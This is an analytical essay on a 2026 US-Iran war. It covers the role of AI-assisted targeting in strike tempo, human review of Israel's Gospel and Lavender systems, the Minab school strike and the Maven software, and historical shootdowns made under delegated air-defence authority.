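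Not everyone accepts that the campaign failed. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), a digest of the debate, includes Lance Gordon's argument that the strikes have limited Iran's nuclear, conventional and proxy power indefinitely. Gordon compares the outcome to the containment of Iraq after 1991, when the regime survived but could do less. On that view, the fast strikes did bring a strategic gain, though a smaller one than Trump promised. The main problem with this argument is the closure of the strait, because a contained Iran could not hold up a large share of the world's oil trade. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* adds that the two sides want such different things that it is hard to say who is ahead.

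### Slow campaigns with unclear aims

The war was fast and its purpose was unclear, and either could explain the result, which weakens Feldstein's inference. American forces fought long, indecisive wars with shifting objectives in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as O'Connor points out, mostly before anyone used AI to find targets. Speed is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure, but it could still make it more likely or bring it on sooner.

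The record of air campaigns also suggests that the aim matters more than the pace. Airpower "has never by itself toppled a government", according to the Stimson Center. CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* finds that airpower alone has achieved striking results when the objectives were right. Robert Pape's study of more than 30 campaigns, which Schmitt cites, found that bombing works best when it convinces an enemy that its military plan cannot succeed. Killing leaders and punishing civilians have a much poorer record. If the aim was regime change, bombing was unlikely to achieve it at any speed.

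A slower campaign in Iran might have gone worse, because Iran would have had more time to fire its missiles and move its leaders and uranium out of reach. After the spring, US forces alternated between bursts of strikes and pauses, which Iran used to recover. This slower phase did no better, but it isn't a fair test of a slower campaign, because by then Khamenei was dead, the best targets were gone and Iran knew it could survive.

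The strongest argument for a slower start is that when a campaign unfolds over months, leaders have time to notice that they disagree about its purpose. In Kosovo, allied governments argued over targets while the bombing continued, which repeatedly made them discuss what they were prepared to do and why. This delayed the campaign and possibly led to more deaths, but it may have helped them keep to a limited aim that Milosevic could eventually accept. The argument is speculative. Governments can also spend months arguing about details, and Washington had still not agreed on an aim after nine months.

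### Evidence that could separate tempo from aims

At least three explanations fit what is publicly known, and they predict different things about records that are still secret.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Speed helped, but leaders had no plan to use it | Iran's commanders could not coordinate in the first days, and recovered while Washington was deciding what to do next |
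| Speed made little difference | Iran's leaders concluded early on that they could outlast bombing at any pace |
| Speed did harm | US leaders neglected plans for a long war because they expected rapid strikes to end it, or attacked before making an offer Iran might have accepted |

The most useful American records would be the histories of individual targets, showing when each was listed, approved and attacked. These would settle how much the first day's strikes relied on earlier work and show how long finished strike plans waited for a political decision. Records of prewar meetings could show whether Trump's forecast of four to five weeks came from estimates of how fast the military could hit targets. If it did, Feldstein's charge would have direct support. If the forecast came from a belief that Iranians would rise up once Khamenei was dead, faster targeting would have had little to do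 with the mistake.

Daily counts of American strikes and Iranian launches would be of limited help in judging whether the strikes reduced later attacks. A launcher that fires gives away its position and so attracts a strike. Days with many launches would therefore also have many strikes, even if each strike reduced later attacks. Researchers would need to know which launchers US forces had found before those launchers fired.

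Too few other wars are similar enough to separate the two causes by comparison. That would require fast and slow campaigns with clear aims, and fast and slow ones with unclear aims. The 2026 Iran war and Vietnam both had unclear aims, but the Iran campaign was fast and Vietnam was slow. Kosovo was slow, and its aims stayed fairly steady. The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were quick and had a narrow aim. Schmitt considers them relatively effective but notes that the government went back to war within a year, partly over the same nuclear programme. There is no long, AI-assisted campaign with a clear and limited aim to compare these with.

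War games could fill some of the gap. Organizers could give many teams of officers and officials the same forces and opponent, then randomly assign them to fast or slow targeting and to fixed or changing political aims. They could record how often each team discussed how the war should end, when it first offered terms, and whether it kept striking after it ran out of useful targets. If teams with fast targeting thought less about the ending even when their aims were fixed, speed itself would be part of the problem. Such games could reveal little about how the Iranian government would respond, but they can test Feldstein's claim because it concerns the American side.

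## Human review of AI-nominated targets in Gaza and Minab

Faster targeting also puts pressure on the people who approve individual strikes. In Gaza, which Israel began bombing after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, one Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each person whom software had marked as a suspected militant. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, US missiles hit a primary school on the first morning of the 2026 war and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases had listed the site as military for years. The Israeli and US militaries both say that people, not software, decide what to strike.

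### How Gospel and Lavender worked

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find buildings and other objects, and Lavender to find people. Gospel compares data from many sources and suggests places that may belong to an armed group, according to the IDF (2024). The IDF first used it in operations in 2021. RUSI, a London defence institute, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, whose software reportedly produces targets for brigades and divisions.

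Lavender, which dates from 2020, scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone or address, or appeared in Hamas files. Changes of address may have become a less useful clue during the war, because by late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people inside Gaza, most of the population.

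Analysts could query Gospel, which also drew on Lavender's estimates. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that an analyst could use Gospel to find a place that kept appearing in reports about a suspect, which in Gaza would often be the family home. Other automated systems indicated when the suspect had arrived there, according to Fortune (2024).

The military announced that it had hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. Software does not explain all of that, because commanders had also chosen to bomb more kinds of building. That choice would have lengthened the target list even if analysts had worked by hand. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, notes that the military classed 1,329 of the targets as "power targets", meaning high-rises and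 public buildings. Three of the sources said the military hit such targets to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

### A limit on civilian deaths, set in advance

Within hours of the 7 October attack, the Israeli military changed its rules so that a strike on a fairly low-ranking Hamas member could harm up to 20 civilians, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently acted within the law. The limit was far higher for the most senior Hamas commanders. +972's sources said the command knowingly accepted hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one.

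Target files already contained an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. An officer could compare that estimate with a preset limit and approve the strike without asking a senior commander whether the target justified those deaths.

Suppose that software and analysts produce 400 targets, each with an estimate of 12 civilian deaths. If officers can approve strikes only up to a limit of five expected civilian deaths, a senior commander has to consider all 400, which would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If the limit is 20, the officers can approve every target themselves. The commander has then accepted 4,800 expected deaths through a single act of pre-delegation, possibly without seeing any of the files.

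NATO's commanding general in the Kosovo war had a similar threshold of 20 civilian casualties, but approved 778 fixed targets in the whole war. Israel hit more than three times as many targets in five days. The total harm that a limit permits therefore depends heavily on how many targets officers apply it to, and commanders may not know that number when they set the limit.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and do not allow approval by category. A common limit of 20 could be compatible with this if officers still rejected some strikes below it, but not if they treated any lower estimate as sufficient for approval. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, so very deadly strikes were common, but its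 count cannot show what planners had expected or whether software had suggested the targets.

Sources disagree about how accurate the estimates are. One +972 source said the military knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". Fortune cites a later +972 investigation in which other sources said some systems often misjudged how many people were in a building. If a program consistently counts half the occupants, a limit of 20 will allow strikes that kill 40. Such a fault would affect every strike that relies on the program, unlike a single miscount by an analyst.

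### Twenty seconds for each name

The 20-second figure comes from +972's investigation of Lavender, which Longreads (2024) quotes. The investigation reports that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent their 20 seconds making sure the target was male.

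According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, +972 also reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong and that the military tolerated this. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among them.

At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Half-hour reviews would take 18,500 hours, but 100 analysts could share that work and finish in 185 hours. The length of the list therefore did not make 20-second reviews necessary. Opinio Juris makes a related point, that the tools might have been a useful start if the military had employed enough analysts to investigate their suggestions.

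The IDF rejects the claim that either system selects targets. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives soldiers may attack. The IDF says an analyst must examine each suggestion thoroughly, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says it regularly updates and verifies the data. RUSI, however, found no sign of a process for correcting the model during operations, and IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute's yearbook, lists a lack of checks after strikes among critics' concerns.

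Much of the IDF's denial could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. A person who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the formal decision. The evidence for the looser limits is stronger than the evidence for the 20-second approvals, which comes from one anonymous source. The military has admitted changing its rules, and the Times interviewed many people.

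Computer logs could settle much of this if they recorded how long analysts kept each file open and how many suggestions they rejected. Outsiders could then compare the rejection rate with the reported error rate. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts rejected only one in 1,000, they were not usefully reviewing the list. The IDF's account doesn't say how long analysts spent on each file or how many suggestions they rejected.

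### The strike on the school

Shajarah Tayyebeh was a two-storey primary school with boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the morning of 28 February from survivors' accounts and Iranian media. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were sending children home, but many parents had half an hour's warning or less. At about 11.20 a.m. a missile hit the school, and a second followed within about a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said that teachers had moved pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room.

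Reported death tolls range from about 150 to more than 175. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor lowered Iran's official count from 168 to 156 in April, after investigators used DNA to identify remains. The 156 include 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) still attributed "more than 175" to Iranian officials in July. The lists of names are the best evidence, and they support a total just under 160.

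Two US officials told Turse that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the attack. One called it a "targeting error", in which the military mistook the school for part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' naval base beside it. According to Turse, one official also said that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

### How the school stayed on the list

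The building was once inside the base's perimeter. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that, according to satellite images, a wall went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a tool with no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

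The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they were newer than the 2018 picture with the playground, and a careful look at them might have saved the school. It would not have protected the clinic next door, where the blast killed a pharmacy technician, because the clinic's wall did not go up until 2022 or 2023, according to Brumfiel.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the checks that should have followed. The base was probably a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare new and old satellite images, but a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to ask.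 In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, too, every check relied on data that did not show the building's new use.

### Bloomberg's findings

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes the investigation in detail. Its headline overstates the findings, which include outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary from a Ukrainian news site, likewise lists old data and images alongside Maven.

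Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the staff had worked under a 2022 strategy that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack.

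The old team could not have checked every target on the eve of the war. At half an hour per target, ten people would each have needed 50 hours to get through 1,000 targets. But they could have checked the list over the preceding months, or started with sites near homes and schools. The cuts probably affected this earlier work more than any checks in the last two days.

According to Bloomberg, the order for a very large attack came in late February. Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours, and some at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags errors that people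 missed.

### An old mistake or a new one

Neither the account from Albergotti's sources nor the one in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* blames a language model. Albergotti's sources say analysts overlooked the changes in the satellite images or failed to put public information about the school into the target database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The heise online article relays a slightly different explanation, in which people left the entry uncorrected for years and a system like Maven then processed it without enough human review.

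Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, as the Israeli sources describe, or to stop looking for problems because the software has not flagged any. Bloomberg's report that staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence fits the second pattern.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account from CNN. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, but that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". If that is right, people trusted the software too little. The two reports may concern different software, since a database can attach a warning that Maven does not display. But they call for different remedies, because training people to be more sceptical of software would help with the problem Bloomberg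 described and might worsen the one CNN described.

Experiments are of limited help in choosing between them. The West Point cadets had to identify a target with an algorithm's advice, whereas the difficulty at Minab was doubting a target that looked settled. A closer test would give officers a long queue of targets, a known number of which had outdated files, and vary the time allowed and whether the software gave warnings.

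The original mistake was human and years old. Haste and the staff cuts probably made it less likely that anyone would catch it, although nobody has shown that a slower campaign would have prevented the strike on the school. Hitting many targets quickly also means that a force can repeat a mistake many times before it learns of the first case. If 1% of a target list is out of date, a force that hits 1,000 targets on the first day will make about ten such mistakes. A force that hits 100 will make about one, and can recheck the other 900 targets before continuing.

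That advantage depends on sharing the lesson. According to Bloomberg, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The independent investigator's findings did not reach Central Command until April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the command let only a few officers see information from the interviews while others were still planning strikes.

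### Forty-eight seconds per target

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calculates that reviewers had less than 48 seconds for each target at the start of the Iran war. It divides the first 12 hours by about 900 strikes. The division is correct, but it gives the average interval between strikes, as Arquilla's three minutes did. To get the time available for each review, one also needs the number of reviewers on duty (*k*) and the hours they had (*H*). With *N* targets, the average time for each is:

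*t* = *kH* / *N*

| Reviewers on duty | Hours available | Time for each of 900 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 16 minutes |
| 20 | 48 | 64 minutes |

The 48-second figure assumes that one person reviews every target, starting when the attack starts. The last row uses the longer of Albergotti's review periods and assumes a staff of 20. On those assumptions, if three people had to examine every target in turn, each would have about 21 minutes per target. The true times could be longer or shorter, because nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets. The number of strikes may also differ from the number of targets, since one target may need several missiles.

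The Israeli figure of 20 seconds is a different kind of evidence because it comes from someone describing how long the work took. The Minab case also shows that time alone is not enough to get an error fixed, since analysts had about seven years to correct the entry after one of them noticed the school.

### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version within a week, and a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was continuing. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

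CNN's sources said that as of early July, military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claims about Iran's nuclear sites. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

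The public doesn't know who last checked the Minab file, what Maven displayed, or who dismissed the warnings. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### Using software to look for civilians

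Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person for review. This would suit a case like Minab, because the school had its own website and a public listing that didn't depend on secret files. The software could also check the whole target list months before a war, when a false alarm takes up only an analyst's time.

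If a check flagged 5% of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, people would still have to resolve 650 cases. At an hour per case, Central Command's one remaining specialist would need 81 working days, and the former team of ten would need just over eight. CNN's account suggests that the software would also have to block each flagged strike until a named person had resolved the problem, because officers in a hurry can ignore a warning.

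Using software to show that civilians are absent is riskier. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Israeli tools that use phone connections to nearby masts to estimate how many people remain in an area. Israel had cut Gaza's electricity and bombing had damaged the phone network, so many people had no working phone. Commanders could wrongly conclude that a crowded district was almost empty. A similar count at Minab might have missed most of the people in the school, because few young children carry phones.

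## Shootdowns under delegated authority and their political consequences

Air-defence crews have only minutes or seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat, so governments have long allowed them to fire without asking a minister. A US cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, and an Iranian missile crew destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Each time, political leaders had to deal with a decision that somebody far below them had already carried out, though none of the three shootdowns started a war.

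### How air-defence rules work

Rules of engagement for air defence usually specify how crews identify an aircraft, how they treat one they can't identify, how close it may come, and who must approve the shot. Crews identify an aircraft from evidence such as its course, speed and altitude, its answers to radio calls, and the code from its transponder, a device that replies automatically to radar signals.

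Commanders can tighten or loosen the rules for opening fire as the danger changes. In NATO forces, "weapons free" lets crews fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander who moves from tight to free decides in advance that crews may fire on unidentified aircraft.

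Governments give this authority in advance because an aircraft can get too close while a ship waits for approval to fire. Suppose an aircraft approaches at six nautical miles a minute and a ship must fire before it comes within 10 miles. If approval takes 30 minutes, the ship's radar has to detect the aircraft 190 miles away. The US cruiser in the 1988 case first detected the airliner at 47 miles, which at that speed would have left about six minutes to get approval.

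### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the sequence from the ship's data tapes and crew testimony.

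| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and the crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | The captain tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles, and the commander agrees if it gives a warning first |
| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, and the captain holds fire |
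| 06:53 | A second ship, the USS Sides, gives the last warning on the international distress frequency |
| 06:54 | The Vincennes gives another warning on the military distress frequency, and the captain fires at about 10 miles |

Captain Will Rogers had the authority to defend his ship, the Vincennes. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Washington then revised the rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. Rogers still asked the task force commander for approval. The commander agreed within about a minute but had no time to verify what the Vincennes had reported, so the extra approval provided no independent check.

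The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft at once, correctly showed the airliner climbing and transmitting an ordinary civilian code. But an operator had briefly picked up a military code. It may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the receiver kept listening at the airport's distance until someone moved it by hand. In the last half-minute, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although the console showed it climbing. The large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, and the officer advising Rogers passed on the reports without checking the nearest console.

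A medical team suggested that the petty officer expected an attack and misread data that did not fit one. Automation bias would have helped this crew, because the system's data was correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might have held fire if that data had been his only source of information.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe added that even if the contact had not been labeled an F-14, Rogers would have had to treat it as a possible attacker.

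Crowe meant this as a defence of the crew. But if he was right, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who made earlier decisions. They had made "assumed enemy" the default and sent a cruiser to fight near a shared airport, in a region where air corridors covered at least half of the navigable waters. They also began sending ships the airline schedules only five days before the shootdown.

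The rules still left room for judgement. The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft on radar and judged it no threat, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so its captain risked less by doubting that the aircraft was hostile.

The crew's errors then reached Washington. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. All three details were wrong, and the speed and altitude resembled those in the ship's report. In August, the Pentagon admitted the mistake and cleared the captain and crew, with President Ronald Reagan's agreement, according to the Times' *Pentagon Admits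 Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret but no formal apology, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*. Iran maintained that the United States had provoked its forces and then acted recklessly. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the shootdown, but it was already losing ground in that war, so the shootdown's effect on that decision is uncertain.

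### The Russian Su-24, 24 November 2015

Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border and says that those who fired made no error. The evidence is weaker than for the two airliners because it comes mainly from statements by the governments involved.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Syria shoots down a Turkish jet, and Turkey changes its rules of engagement |
| Before the shootdown | Turkey explains the rules to Russia |
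| 24 November 2015, over five minutes | Turkey gives ten radio warnings |
| The next 17 seconds | Two aircraft cross Turkish airspace, and an F-16 fires at one |
| The same evening | NATO's council meets at Turkey's request |

In its *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*, the Turkish Foreign Ministry calls the shootdown "essentially an implementation of our existing rules of engagement" but doesn't say who gave the order. A cabinet could not have considered the matter in 17 seconds, but five minutes of warnings gave a military headquarters time to respond.

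Turkey says its forces hit the Russian Su-24 bomber inside Turkish airspace without knowing its nationality. President Vladimir Putin said the bomber was over Syria, 0.6 miles from the border, according to Seton Hall University. *Turkish Air Force F-16s ambushed the Su-24 Fencer* (The Aviationist, 2015) sets out Russia's accusation that Turkey planned an ambush. The White House confirmed that the bomber had crossed the border, but only for seconds.

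These accounts differ on when the political choice was made. If Turkey's is right, the government made it years earlier, when it told its forces how to treat aircraft coming from Syria. Once Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, that rule, written after a clash with a weaker neighbour, also applied to a nuclear power. If Russia's account is right, somebody decided on the attack shortly beforehand and used the rule as a pretext.

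By announcing the rule, Turkey gave Russia a chance to avoid the clash. The announcement also made restraint harder for Turkey, because ignoring another incursion would have weakened its next warning. The Turkish Foreign Ministry said afterwards in *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace*, "This is an incident that we wish did not happen." A government can therefore regret the result of its own rule even when its forces follow it.

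The shootdown caused "a major break" in relations between Russia and Turkey, according to a legal study by Doğru and Güçlüten (2022). Russia sent S-400 air-defence missiles and a missile cruiser to protect its forces in Syria, according to Military Wiki. The South China Morning Post's *Crisis over 17 seconds* reported that Putin did not raise the prospect of direct military reprisals. Instead, the Russian foreign minister cancelled a visit and suggested that Russians take their holidays elsewhere. This was a serious threat to Turkey's tourism industry, since 4.5 million Russians had visited the country in 2014.

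### Ukraine International 752, 8 January 2020

When flight PS752 left Tehran, Iran was expecting a counterstrike because it had fired missiles at US positions in Iraq a few hours earlier. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives times accurate to about three seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:30 | The military requires its own clearance for every departure |
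| 02:23:48 | The air-defence coordination centre clears PS752 |
| 02:43:56 | A missile unit detects a target |
| 02:44:21 | The operator tries to report it, but the message does not get through |
| 02:44:41 | The operator fires |
| 02:45:11 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 02:48:23 | The aircraft crashes, killing all 176 people on board |

The operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. The rules required approval from the coordination centre before firing, even if the operator could not reach it. The centre had cleared the flight 21 minutes earlier.

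The crew had not realigned the missile unit's system with north after moving it, so its display gave directions that were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the airport to the southeast, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared at 250 degrees, roughly southwest. It was on its normal path with its transponder working. According to Janes, a Revolutionary Guard commander later said the unit had mistaken it for a cruise missile.

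Iran's report describes a chain of errors that started with the missile unit's alignment. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* accepts that the operator probably misidentified the airliner, and finds nothing to contradict the claim that he lacked approval to fire. But it mainly blames senior officials, who had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace open and not warned the airlines. Nine other flights had left the airport that day, so commanders probably had several chances to notice that targets were appearing in the wrong place.

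Canada did not have Iran's access to witnesses and equipment, and it had lost 55 citizens. Iran had an obvious reason to blame a junior operator. Canada's argument is still persuasive, because closing the airspace would have protected the passengers from any mistake by a missile crew. Canadian investigators thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but was very unlikely to have delegated it to the operator. When communications failed, however, only the operator could decide whether to fire.

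A software display that compared each radar track with the list of cleared flights might have revealed the error, provided that the list reached the unit. An air force could not rely on the list arriving, since a message had failed in this case.

WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts that nobody took responsibility for several days. Canada publicly said on 9 January that an Iranian missile had hit the plane, and Iran admitted it on 11 January. Canada also accused Iran of bulldozing the crash site before investigators arrived. Canada then sought compensation and changes to international accident rules rather than military punishment. Its government believed the shootdown was a mistake, but not that a few junior personnel were to blame for it.

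### Patriot batteries and recent friendly fire

Automated classification can give a crew the wrong answer. Abraham (2026) recalls in *Iran war* that US air defences shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy fighter during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two shootdowns killed three airmen and involved Patriot missile batteries, whose software sorts radar tracks into types of threat. The software classified the British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

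The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They made the formal decision, but the software had already labelled the aircraft a missile, which influenced the rule they applied. A missile diving at the battery justified immediate self-defence, whereas an aircraft would normally have called for more checks. Narrower missile categories would produce fewer false alarms but might miss some real missiles, and the designers had to accept one of those risks long before the crew saw the track.

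Friendly fire has continued despite better equipment. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea. A Navy investigation released a year later blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among the ships, according to Abraham.

On 2 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that an Iranian missile hit another jet flown by one of the pilots about a month later. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The military has not published a full explanation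 of that loss, and there is no public evidence that AI caused it or the losses over Kuwait.

Washington immediately treated the Kuwaiti shootdowns as a mistake. This was easier because the crews survived and because Kuwait was a partner with no reason to attack. Russia, by contrast, interpreted Turkey's shootdown of a single bomber as an ambush. Leaders may therefore judge intent as much by their earlier relations with the other government as by evidence from the shootdown.

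### The U-2 over Cuba, 27 October 1962

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), a blog history, reports that the general in charge of Soviet air defences gave the order after failing to reach the Soviet commander in Cuba. He knew the plane had flown over a Soviet cruise-missile battery. Like the Iranian operator in 2020, he could not reach his superior and had to decide himself whether to fire or let the aircraft go.

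President John F. Kennedy had already approved a plan on 23 October under which officials would recommend immediate retaliation if hostile fire brought down a U-2, according to minutes from the National Security Council (1962). Kennedy kept the final decision, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could make it if the president was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. Aircraft on alert could destroy a missile site within two hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*.

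When the news arrived, Kennedy asked, "How do we interpret this?" McNamara did not know, according to History News Network's account of the White House tapes. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, argued that the other side had fired the first shot. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended attacking the missile site the next day.

Kennedy put off the decision. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that he first wanted to know whether the attacks would continue and how Moscow would reply to the American offer. Reconnaissance flights would go ahead without fighter escorts, so pilots bore some of the risk of waiting.

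The heads of the Air Force and Army also opposed hitting a single site because they feared retaliation and saw little to gain, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. The Joint Chiefs had just recommended a major air strike on Cuba within two days, followed by an invasion, so the objection did not reflect general caution.

The delay had a limit. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records Kennedy saying at 9 p.m. that if Cuban or Soviet forces fired on American planes the next day, and the results of talks with the Russians were known, US aircraft should destroy the missile sites. By then Moscow was close to a settlement. On 28 October the Soviet defence minister told the commander in Cuba, "you were too hasty in shooting down the US U-2", and ordered him to begin dismantling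 the missiles (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962).

If Kennedy had delegated the decision to retaliate in advance, American aircraft could have bombed a Soviet missile crew that afternoon. Nobody can know whether Moscow would still have backed down. Its leaders would have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of Soviet soldiers, in a crisis that an unauthorized shot had already made worse.

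### The case for pre-delegation

Waiting for approval can also kill people. The attack on the Stark showed how vulnerable a ship was if its crew waited too long, and Crowe warned that Iran's Silkworm missiles could reach shipping within seconds of launch. In a mass attack, even a quick approval process would fail. If 100 drones arrive over ten minutes and one official spends a minute on each, the official can review only ten. Early in the 2026 war, Iran fired far more drones and missiles than that.

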